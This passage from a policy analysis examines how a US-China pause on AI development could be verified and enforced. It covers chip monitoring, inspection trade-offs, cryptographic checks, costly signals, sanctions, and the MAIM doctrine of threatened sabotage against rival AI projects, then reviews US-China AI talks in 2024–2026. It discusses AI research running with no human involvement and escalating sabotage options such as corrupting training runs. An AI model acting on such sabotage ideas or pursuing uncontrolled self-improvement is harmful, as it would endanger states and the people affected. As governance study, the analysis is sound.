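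This technology is not ready. As of 2026, the monitoring hardware consisted of prototypes and demonstrations, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Harack and colleagues expect new features inside chips to take several years to design, produce and spread, and they see no obvious way for one side to prove that such a feature has no hidden purpose. Devices outside the chip are simpler to build and inspect, and might take as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and do not expect either approach to be dependable against a determined government until researchers solve a list of open problems.

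### Could governments wait too long?

Gan's window starts to shrink when a pause begins. *The Closing Window* covers the period before governments have agreed to anything. In it, Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to, and judges whether each could be undone.

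- **Four are reversible.** A government that refuses inspections today could accept them tomorrow.
- **Six are difficult to reverse.** One is the spread of chips to so many owners that nobody can account for them.
- **Five are almost impossible to reverse.** These include more efficient training methods and the creation or release of a dangerous model.

Estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient range from 3 to 60 times per year. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10^25 operations to train today. It would fit under a cap of 10^24 operations in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. Barnett therefore thinks that a cap intended to last more than a few months must come with limits on research, which are harder to verify than limits on chips.

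Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch small groups of chips as well as large data centers. Training the model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it, and the developer cannot prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

This is a serious problem for Plan A, which would pause only once AI matched top human experts. Barnett counts any system that can substantially automate AI research as dangerous in this sense. By that standard, the pause would start after the period when it would have been easiest to verify.

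Barnett recommends steps that cost little now, such as recording where chips are, keeping chip production among a few producers and paying for better monitoring hardware. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie. That uncertainty is a good reason to take inexpensive precautions early, but it is not evidence that a point of no return is near.

### When inspection is itself a threat

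Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard that expense as negligible next to the cost of an arms race. They argue that the real obstacle is what inspectors learn, since an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In one model of arms control, an agreement is possible only if monitoring reveals enough that the inspected state would probably be caught cheating, but not so much that the other state gains a large military advantage. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements, and the two states keep arming even though a deal could have left both better off.

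They find this trade-off in three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries:

- **Iraq after 1991.** Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. Other governments could not be sure that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, and this contributed to the war of 2003.
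- **Europe between the world wars.** France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker. Britain resisted them because they would expose its own military weaknesses. The limits on battleships succeeded partly because spies could count battleships without inspections.
- **The Cold War.** Most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. The two sides accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they thought the risk was small.

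Including this loss of security in Gan's example shortens the agreement. Suppose each country loses 0.3 in security by admitting inspectors, whether or not anyone cheats. After a year, the gain from cooperating, after monitoring costs, is also 0.3, so cooperation ends at about month 12 instead of month 18.9. If the loss were more than 0.64, the two countries would never start cooperating.

Inspections of AI data centers may be especially revealing, because a tour could expose a company's methods or a military's plans. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence would be far more dangerous than an ordinary arms race, so governments should accept more exposure to avoid it. That argument will persuade only governments that already believe the race is that dangerous.

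The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has a more encouraging record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes an agency report that found no substantiated leak of confidential inspection data since 1970, and no complaint of one from any government. The agency was assessing itself, and much of what it inspects is less sensitive than a frontier AI laboratory. Still, a neutral body has apparently kept secrets that states would not have shown to a rival.

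Politics also affects whether governments will accept inspectors. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that rivals accept intrusive monitoring when they become less certain of each other's intentions. A government that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in an agreement. If turmoil or new leadership in the rival country makes cooperation look possible, the government may risk an agreement, but only with strong checks. Vaynman opens with the 1987 missile treaty, which American officials negotiated while disagreeing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

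### Can a state prove compliance without revealing its secrets?

Cryptography might ease the trade-off by letting a rival learn whether a rule was kept and nothing more. Harack and colleagues propose a system that works roughly like this:

1. As a data center runs, its hardware produces a short code for each piece of work. The code fixes what the data was without revealing it, much like a sealed envelope.
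2. The owner later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data center that both countries built and guard together, and that neither can search.
3. Computers there check that the data matches the codes, so the owner cannot substitute something harmless.
4. They then run agreed tests, such as measuring the size of a training run. The rival may also supply tests that the owner never sees.
5. Only the results leave the building.

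The codes could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from new devices on the network cables. Using both would give each side a second source if it distrusted the first. Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, would let a developer prove a single fact about a model mathematically, without a neutral building. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse consider it too expensive for all but narrow uses in AI.

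Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data center computing in 2025, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and include rapid gains in efficiency and military use of the same data centers. They expect only limited success in verifying rules on AI in weapons, because weapons move around and armed forces will not open them to inspection.

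Five years of work begun in 2025 would finish in 2030, a year after Plan A's agreement and well before its pause. But the estimate assumes that governments pay for the work, and it covers only keeping what the chips compute secret. Inspectors would still have to know where the chips are and visit them to check that nobody had altered the hardware. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI data centers away from sensitive military equipment, starting before any agreement exists, so that inspectors visiting the data centers would learn less about the equipment.

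## How does this approach compare with building trust and with enforcement?

Incentives alone may not sustain a long AI pause. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes so expensive after about 19 months that neither country would keep paying for it. Trust could reduce the need for monitoring if each government came to believe that its rival meant no harm. Enforcement could make the punishment for cheating so severe that even a modest chance of discovery would deter it.

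### When does a peaceful gesture convince?

A hostile government can make friendly speeches as easily as a peaceful one. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) models how states can show good intentions through costly signals, which are steps that a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to take. Kydd finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

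Gan's payoffs show why a sacrifice is not enough by itself. Suppose both sides would race without a gesture, but a gesture would persuade the rival to hold back.

1. A peaceful state gains C − R, or 1.5, because it will hold back too.
2. A hostile state gains T − R, or 2.2, because it will break out once the rival relaxes.
3. If the gesture costs both kinds of state the same, the hostile one will pay for it whenever the peaceful one would.
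4. The gesture is convincing only if it costs a peaceful state less than 1.5 and a hostile state more than 2.2.

A state can therefore make a convincing gesture by giving up something that mainly a hostile state would want. On December 7, 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, whatever the West did. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The Soviet Union would have needed those divisions to invade Western Europe but could defend itself without them. In Kydd's account, sacrifices such as the withdrawals from Eastern Europe and Afghanistan changed American minds where earlier gestures had not.

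The signal was somewhat ambiguous because the Soviet economy was in trouble, which gave even a hostile leader some reason to save money on troops. George H. W. Bush became president six weeks after the speech, and his administration spent its first months reviewing policy before it responded.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support for it. Their results count against the view that states must always assume the worst about each other, although participants in an experiment do not risk their country's survival.

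Reassurance also requires some initial trust. Suppose a gesture lowers a state's payoff by 0.5 whatever the rival is like, but raises it by 1.5 if the rival is peaceful. The state should make the gesture only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the rival is peaceful. Gorbachev's early domestic reforms avoided this difficulty. Between 1985 and 1987 he released dissidents from internal exile and made it easier for Soviet Jews to emigrate. Western governments came to trust him more, and the reforms gave them no military opening to exploit. A law that restrained a country's own AI developers for domestic reasons might reassure a rival in a similar way, provided it did not slow them so much that the rival could pull ahead.

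Peaceful intent becomes harder to signal as the value of a breakout grows. If a breakout is worth 10, a hostile state gains 9 by seeming peaceful, so it would have to lose more than 9 by making the gesture, while a peaceful state would have to lose less than 1.5. This is why Patell and Guest expect most sacrifices to fail as signals when one side is close to a decisive advantage. Admitting inspectors may be the best available gesture, because a state that plans to cheat could lose the whole value of its breakout, while an honest state would lose only some secrecy.

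### What does distrust cost?

Governments sometimes misjudge each other and so fail to reach an agreement that both would have preferred to no agreement. Larson calls this a missed opportunity in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*. Realist scholars usually attribute such failures to conflicting interests or to the uncertainty states face without a government above them. Larson adds a psychological explanation, which is that policymakers who already distrust a rival tend to dismiss its cooperative proposals, so they never get the evidence that might change their minds. Some leaders also encourage distrust of a foreign enemy because it helps justify their rule or their foreign policy.

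Deterrence does not solve this problem, because two governments have to negotiate before they can agree on inspections. A government that sees every proposal as a trick will not reach an agreement.

Trust could also save money on monitoring. At the start of Gan's 36-month pause, enough monitoring to deter a breakout costs each country 0.86. Without it, the leading country would save that amount but lose 1.9 (2.5 minus 0.6) if its rival broke out. It would therefore expect to gain from skipping the monitoring if it put the chance of a breakout below 45% (0.86 / 1.9).

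The required level of trust is not demanding, but it rises with what the leader stands to lose. If a successful breakout left the leader with −5 instead of 0.6, the chance would have to be below 11%. The saving also disappears if the belief is wrong. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its weapons program after signing it.

### Do Washington and Beijing need trust first?

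Researchers who favor cooperation on AI disagree about how much trust it needs. In the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the two governments to build confidence before they discuss limits. Technical experts from both countries would meet regularly to compare how they test AI models and reduce risks such as the use of AI in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. Neither side would make its own safety measures conditional on the other's. Red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come later, once this process "restores a minimum level of trust".

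MacCarthy and Schonander take as their model the 2024 statement in which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two sides, they write, negotiated only when and how to announce it, since each already considered the policy wise. MacCarthy and Schonander reject more ambitious plans, including a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for talks that would place some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities.

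Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, relies less on trust. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview published before the May 2026 summit between Xi and President Donald Trump, Chan said that work against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI "does not require broad trust, strategic alignment, or compromise on national interests". He suggested non-binding safety guidelines, limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, and an emergency hotline. Common guidelines would stop attackers from looking for the least restricted model in either country, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". But he thought neither government was likely to accept binding limits on military AI.

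Xiao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls trust "not just desirable, but essential for stability". AI acts so fast that a government has little time to tell a malfunction from an attack, and a government that distrusts its rival is more likely to assume an attack. But Xiao urges both countries to engage "even in the absence of trust" and to build trust gradually.

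These positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different problems. Chan mostly discusses attacks by third parties, which both governments want to prevent, so neither gains much by cheating. Xiao worries about a crisis in which officials must guess a rival's intentions within minutes, when inspections would come too late. MacCarthy and Schonander's advice to wait for trust is harder to defend for limits on AI development. Exchanges that are easy for both sides are a poor test of whether either would keep a promise that required sacrifice, and by the time trust developed, limits might come too late to help.

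### Sanctions and control of chips

The simplest form of enforcement is a sanction, such as a trade ban, on a country that breaks the agreement. To deter a breakout that would otherwise succeed, the sanction must impose a loss at least as large as the country's gain from cheating. With Gan's payoffs, that loss must be at least 0.7 if punishment is certain, and 1.4 if there is only an even chance of it. If a breakout is worth 10, the loss must be at least 7.5 even when punishment is certain. A state with a decisive advantage might also be able to force the others to lift the sanction.

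A sanction deters cheating only if it depends on what the target does. A sanction that applies regardless lowers the target's payoffs for cheating, complying and racing by the same amount, so the cheating threshold stays at 0.32. American controls on exports of advanced chips to China are mostly unconditional in this way. They are meant to limit China's AI capabilities, and China cannot end them by adopting better safety rules.

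Export controls could also make an agreement either easier or harder to keep. A follower with fewer chips needs longer to overtake the leader, which gives monitors more time to discover a breakout. But in Gan's model, a follower that expects a smaller share of control has less to lose by cheating.

Governments can impose such controls quickly. MacCarthy and Schonander report that on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, the American government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to it. Anthropic withdrew the model from public use until the government lifted the order. Washington could use controls as an incentive by offering to relax them in return for Chinese restraint, but MacCarthy and Schonander oppose any such trade and want the subject kept out of talks on AI risk. Keeping it out protects the talks from a bitter dispute, but also gives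 up one of the few things Washington could offer.

A club of supplier countries could make access to chips conditional from the start. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency that would certify each country's rules for advanced AI. Under a linked Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. A chip registry and random checks would help members enforce the rule.

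The idea depends on how few companies can make the necessary equipment. According to Belfield, each dual-use (civilian and military) item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A country outside the club would struggle to buy what it needed elsewhere.

This would probably work better on countries that depend on imports than on China, which is developing its own chips and could respond to exclusion by speeding up that work. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the plan would be much weaker if developers found ways to train advanced models with far less computing power, or to spread the training across many sites. The full arrangement might also take years or decades to build.

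### The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of enforcement that needs no treaty. It argues that no major power would let a rival build a superintelligence that might dominate it, and that each could threaten to sabotage the other's project before it is finished. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

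The threatened actions would become more severe if the rival kept going:

1. Spying on the project.
2. Secretly interfering with it, for example by corrupting a training run.
3. Openly attacking the data center or its power supply through computer networks.
4. Destroying the data center with missiles.

If the threat works, neither side has to carry it out. Each expects a bid for superintelligence to fail, so both have a reason to negotiate a slower pace.

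MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in what the threat is meant to prevent. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack. Tan uses a simple condition to show how this threat deters a first strike. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the victim's nuclear weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of attacking. Striking first is worthwhile only if the value of the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

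If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth about 12 to justify a strike with a 90% chance of success, but 910 to justify one with a 10% chance. Tan's model of an AI race has no comparable protection, because the first state to control AGI dominates every other state and need not fear retaliation. A rival that wants to stop that state must act before its project succeeds.

#### What would the threat have to achieve?

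A sabotage threat deters a breakout only if the rival is likely to notice the project, choose to act and succeed. If each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall chance is 34%, just above the 32% needed under Gan's payoffs. If a breakout is worth 10, each step would need about a 94% chance.

These figures assume that a failed breakout leaves the cheat with the race payoff of 1.0. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that challenges this assumption. The objection is that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. If sabotage only returns both sides to mutual restraint, the cheat gets 2.5, the same as if it had complied, so it would lose nothing by trying, however likely the sabotage was to succeed.

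Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that its persistence would convince others it was hostile and justify stronger measures. They add that even if MAIM failed to stop a determined state, it could push that state towards less risky ways of developing AI. Their reply makes sense, but it means deterrence depends on penalties beyond stopping the project, and those penalties carry the greatest risk of war.

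#### Which actions would trigger sabotage?

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, since a country could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly concludes that deterrence would need red lines that each side communicated clearly and could monitor.

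Hendrycks and Khoja name one trigger, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They also defend some vagueness about triggers. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

The boundary they choose may be hard to see. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think AI may already be in the early stages of improving itself, since coding systems now do so much of the engineering. A developer can hand over the remaining human tasks one at a time. The speed is also disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, but David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence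 Research Institute (MIRI) has warned that it might take only days or weeks, too short for a rival to respond.

#### Would a government carry out the threat?

Sabotage could lead to a larger conflict. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that they fear nuclear retaliation more than an uncertain chance of American domination. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over what looks like harmless research, but think either might risk one if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

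A rival's threat to attack an AI project is therefore least believable now, when governments are unsure what AI will make possible. By the time the rival is worried enough to attack, the project may be well advanced and both governments may be expecting a conflict.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates this danger, since frightened states would consider sabotage even without a doctrine for it. Agreed escalation steps would at least make their behavior more predictable. This is a good reason to discuss sabotage in advance, but it does not show that the threat will deter anyone.

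#### Could sabotage reach its target?

MIRI also questions whether sabotage would be possible in time. According to its *Refining MAIM*, the proposal assumes that rivals can observe AI progress up to some level and stop it there, before anyone builds a system smarter than humans. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that rivals could do this, because a state could put data centers underground, divide the work among many sites or rebuild what it lost.

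Hendrycks and Khoja think that today's AI projects are easy to disrupt. The largest data centers cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most AI companies have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. But these weaknesses could disappear as governments take AI more seriously. If a state protected its computers from spying and cyberattacks, its rival would lose the options least likely to start a war, and missiles might be the only way left to stop the state's project.

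*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also points out that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch the work and sabotage it. A company probably could not maintain that level of security on purpose.

Some researchers would rather reduce what a state can lose than threaten its rival. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasizes resilience, and compares it with the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Resilience raises the payoff S. A state that could survive its rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack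 before it happened.

### Can pressure lead to a deal that benefits both sides?

The technology researcher Eric Drexler proposes a milder kind of pressure in *Coercive Cooperation*. It is meant to push a rival into an arrangement that would benefit both sides, but that the rival resists out of distrust, habit or ignorance of what is possible. Drexler expects advanced AI to make strong defenses and reliable verification practical, so two countries could both be safe without either dominating the other.

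Drexler's example gives each side 95 if both seek defensive security. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both do, each gets an uncertain result between those extremes. If that result is worth zero on average, the cheating threshold is (100 − 95) / (100 − 0), or 5%, so any greater chance of discovering a breakout in time would be enough to deter it. The threshold is low because Drexler assumes that AI will create so much wealth that victory adds little to what cooperation provides.

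Much of the pressure would come from warnings instead of threats, a distinction Drexler takes from Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish, and carrying it out may do too much harm to the side that made it. A warning describes what will happen anyway, for example that an unlimited race could destroy both countries. Warnings are easier to believe and less insulting. Drexler also expects some officials in the rival government to already agree with such a warning.

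One part of the proposal could backfire. If a rival understands that mutual security is possible and still rejects it, Drexler treats the refusal as a sign of hostile intentions and sees further military preparation as a natural response. But the rival may doubt that the defensive technology will work, especially while nobody has built it. Mistaking that doubt for hostility is the kind of mistake Larson blames for missed agreements.

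### Do states break treaties on purpose?

The case for enforcement depends partly on why states break agreements. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments usually intend to keep the treaties they sign. When they fail, it is most often because the terms are unclear, the government lacks the money, skill or authority to carry them out, or the necessary changes take time. Sanctions are then a poor remedy. They are expensive to impose, hard to organize, and useless against a government that is trying to comply and can't. Chayes and Chayes recommended openness, help for governments that need it, and ways to settle disputes about what a treaty means.

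Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states may keep treaties so reliably because most treaties require little of them. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement brings larger gains, but it also increases each state's incentive to cheat, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment.

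If two countries cap AI training runs at a size larger than any run either has planned, both will comply without inspections or penalties, but neither will be any safer. Once a cap blocks runs that a country wants to carry out, that country has an incentive to cheat. Perfect compliance with the high cap would therefore be weak evidence that the two countries could keep to a lower one.

Arms control gives each side of the debate some support. The dispute over testing missile defenses in space came largely from the vague wording of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. But vague wording doesn't explain the secret Soviet germ weapons program. The Biological Weapons Convention clearly banned it, the Soviet Union was able to obey the ban, and the convention gave it little reason to fear being caught.

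AI agreements will probably produce both unintended and deliberate breaches. Early disputes may concern how to count computing power, or a company that its own government has failed to supervise, and punishment would be a mistake in either case. But clarification and technical help would not remove the motive for a secret project to gain a decisive advantage. Governments need to know which kind of breach they face before they respond, and inspectors can also help with that.

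### The three routes compared

| | Building trust | Changing incentives | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What must hold at the start** | Each side sees some chance that the other is peaceful | Both prefer restraint to a race, and can discover cheating in time | Someone is able to punish a breach and would rather do so than ignore it |
| **Cost** | Concessions that a hostile rival could exploit | Monitoring, lost secrecy and slower AI development | Lost trade, retaliation and possibly war |
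| **Speed** | Usually years, though new leaders or a crisis can speed it up | Months for declarations, years for reliable checks on computing | Days for export controls, years for a club of suppliers |
| **Typical failure** | A hostile state pretends to be peaceful, or a peaceful one changes its aims | Technology changes the payoffs or leaves too little time to respond | The punisher backs down, or the conflict grows |
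| **If one side nears a decisive advantage** | Weak, because pretending becomes more rewarding | Weak, unless both can still stop a breakout early | Sanctions lose their force; sabotage becomes more believable and more dangerous |

None of the three approaches is reliable in the last row. Changing incentives has an advantage earlier on, because it can work between governments that suspect each other and does not require either to threaten war. But the new incentives must be in place before the decisive advantage is close.

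### Where the routes help and hinder one another

Inspections can serve all three purposes. They make cheating less attractive, give enforcers evidence of a breach, and let a government show that it probably has little to hide. Pressure can also help bring about inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals will not hurry to open their data centers without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage could be one. They regard MAIM as a temporary arrangement that could develop into agreed verification.

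But fear of sabotage could also make an agreement harder to verify. Inspectors first need a list of data centers, which an attacker could use to choose targets. A government that expects sabotage therefore has good reason to hide its sites, bury them and keep foreigners away. Wildeford and Delaney describe this as an alternative American strategy, in which the United States would protect its data centers, conceal its AI progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack.

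Enforcement can also make trust harder to build. Chan expects Xi to seek a limit on American technology controls because Beijing fears these controls are becoming an effort to contain China. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet set on a race to superintelligence, and warn the United States against provoking one. If they are right, threats designed for a hostile rival could help turn China into one.

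Governments that trust each other's intentions too much may let inspections lapse, which would weaken the other two approaches. But governments with too little trust cannot reassure each other at all. Hendrycks and Khoja state flatly that governments cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores what a state could do to make a promise of restraint credible. Even a partly credible promise would lower the pressure to attack.

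An agreement could reduce the conflict between inspection and sabotage if each government promised not to attack declared data centers that inspectors found to be following the rules, while reserving the right to act against hidden ones. The cap on training would provide the clear trigger that MAIM lacks. Declaring a site would make it safer from attack instead of more exposed, as long as both sides kept the promise.

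## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In 2024 they affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American treasury secretary says the two presidents have since agreed on a similar rule for other major military actions. Neither government has promised to slow its AI development or to admit inspectors.

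### The first talks, 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, but issued no joint statement and announced no joint project. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on AI chips. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese team, instead of the agencies that usually negotiate technical rules on AI. Geopolitechs infers that Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risks, while Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship.

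In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, and the White House announced that they had affirmed the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In an essay in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, R. David Edelman recalls that only a few years earlier, serious defense officials in each country had suspected the other of putting AI in or near its nuclear launch system. The statement followed slow, careful discussions, which experts outside government kept going when there was almost no official contact.

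This issue was well suited to a promise without inspections. Neither side had much to gain by letting unreliable software decide whether to start a nuclear war, but each might have felt pressure to match a rival that did. A public statement could reduce that pressure without requiring either side to give up much.

This short statement can be read in different ways. Patricia Kim, in the same collection, describes it as a pledge to exclude AI from nuclear command and control systems. But under the published wording, AI could still analyze a missile warning or recommend a response, as long as a human made the decision. Kim adds that implementation and verification will matter far more than rhetoric.

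### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Geopolitechs reports that the American government showed little interest in AI safety talks with China after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, and that the two sides mostly discussed chips. That changed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet announced one, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists.

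Trump was less definite when asked about guardrails on Fox News. He said they were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other", then added that he wanted some. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned their technology rivalry.

In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute traces some of the momentum for talks to Mythos, an Anthropic model with formidable hacking abilities that the company had released only to a limited group. Chinese officials at first suspected American hype, but then began to worry that American companies would develop such systems, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this worry gave Beijing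 a real incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication, though Beijing also hopes to use AI agents to leap ahead.

Washington had its own reasons for talking. According to former American officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), the talks could give the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government can therefore want a dialogue without intending to limit its own AI development.

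On September 20, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The AI discussions were part of wider trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. When Xi's state visit to Washington ended on September 25, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in what they call the technology.

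| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel** | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The American text comes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The Chinese government did not use the name in its announcement. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the state news agency's first bulletin on the agreement, also uses only "AI".

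The two governments may well mean the same thing, since Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But anyone who read the term in the researchers' stricter sense could conclude that there was nothing to report through the channel, since no such system exists yet.

At the September summit, the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, although the countries might need both in a military crisis involving an AI system.

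### What came out of Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year. Bessent had said in a speech in New York nine days earlier that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

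In the brief official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always stays under human control. The account contains no pledge on military AI and no plan for carrying out either aim. The White House does not appear to have published its own text on what the leaders agreed about AI.

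The military understanding comes from Bessent. On November 20 he told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in different ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
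- AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

The first version would bar a drone from choosing a target by itself, while the third would allow it as long as a human had ordered the operation. In late November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

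BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the agreement as a decision to establish such guardrails, but Trump described something looser. In the Reuters account carried by the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), he said only that he and Xi thought it would be good to have guardrails, at least minimal ones. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions.

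| Commitment | Who has stated it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | The White House, after the 2024 summit | Affirmed, with no published means of checking |
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments, in September | Next round due in November, with no public report of it found |
| Incident channel | Both governments, in September | Agreed, but no public sign that it is working |
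| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent, before Shenzhen | Expected, not confirmed |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Bessent, after Shenzhen | No published text |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, after Shenzhen | Undefined |

Officials may have met quietly in November, or they may regard the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange. The trade talks are better documented. The same series of summits created a Board of Trade, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the board held its first meeting by video on November 13 and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon.

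Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

### The rivalry beside the talks

On September 8, less than three weeks before the channel was announced, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American AI models. The agencies said the companies used distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. They also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). China called the accusation groundless.

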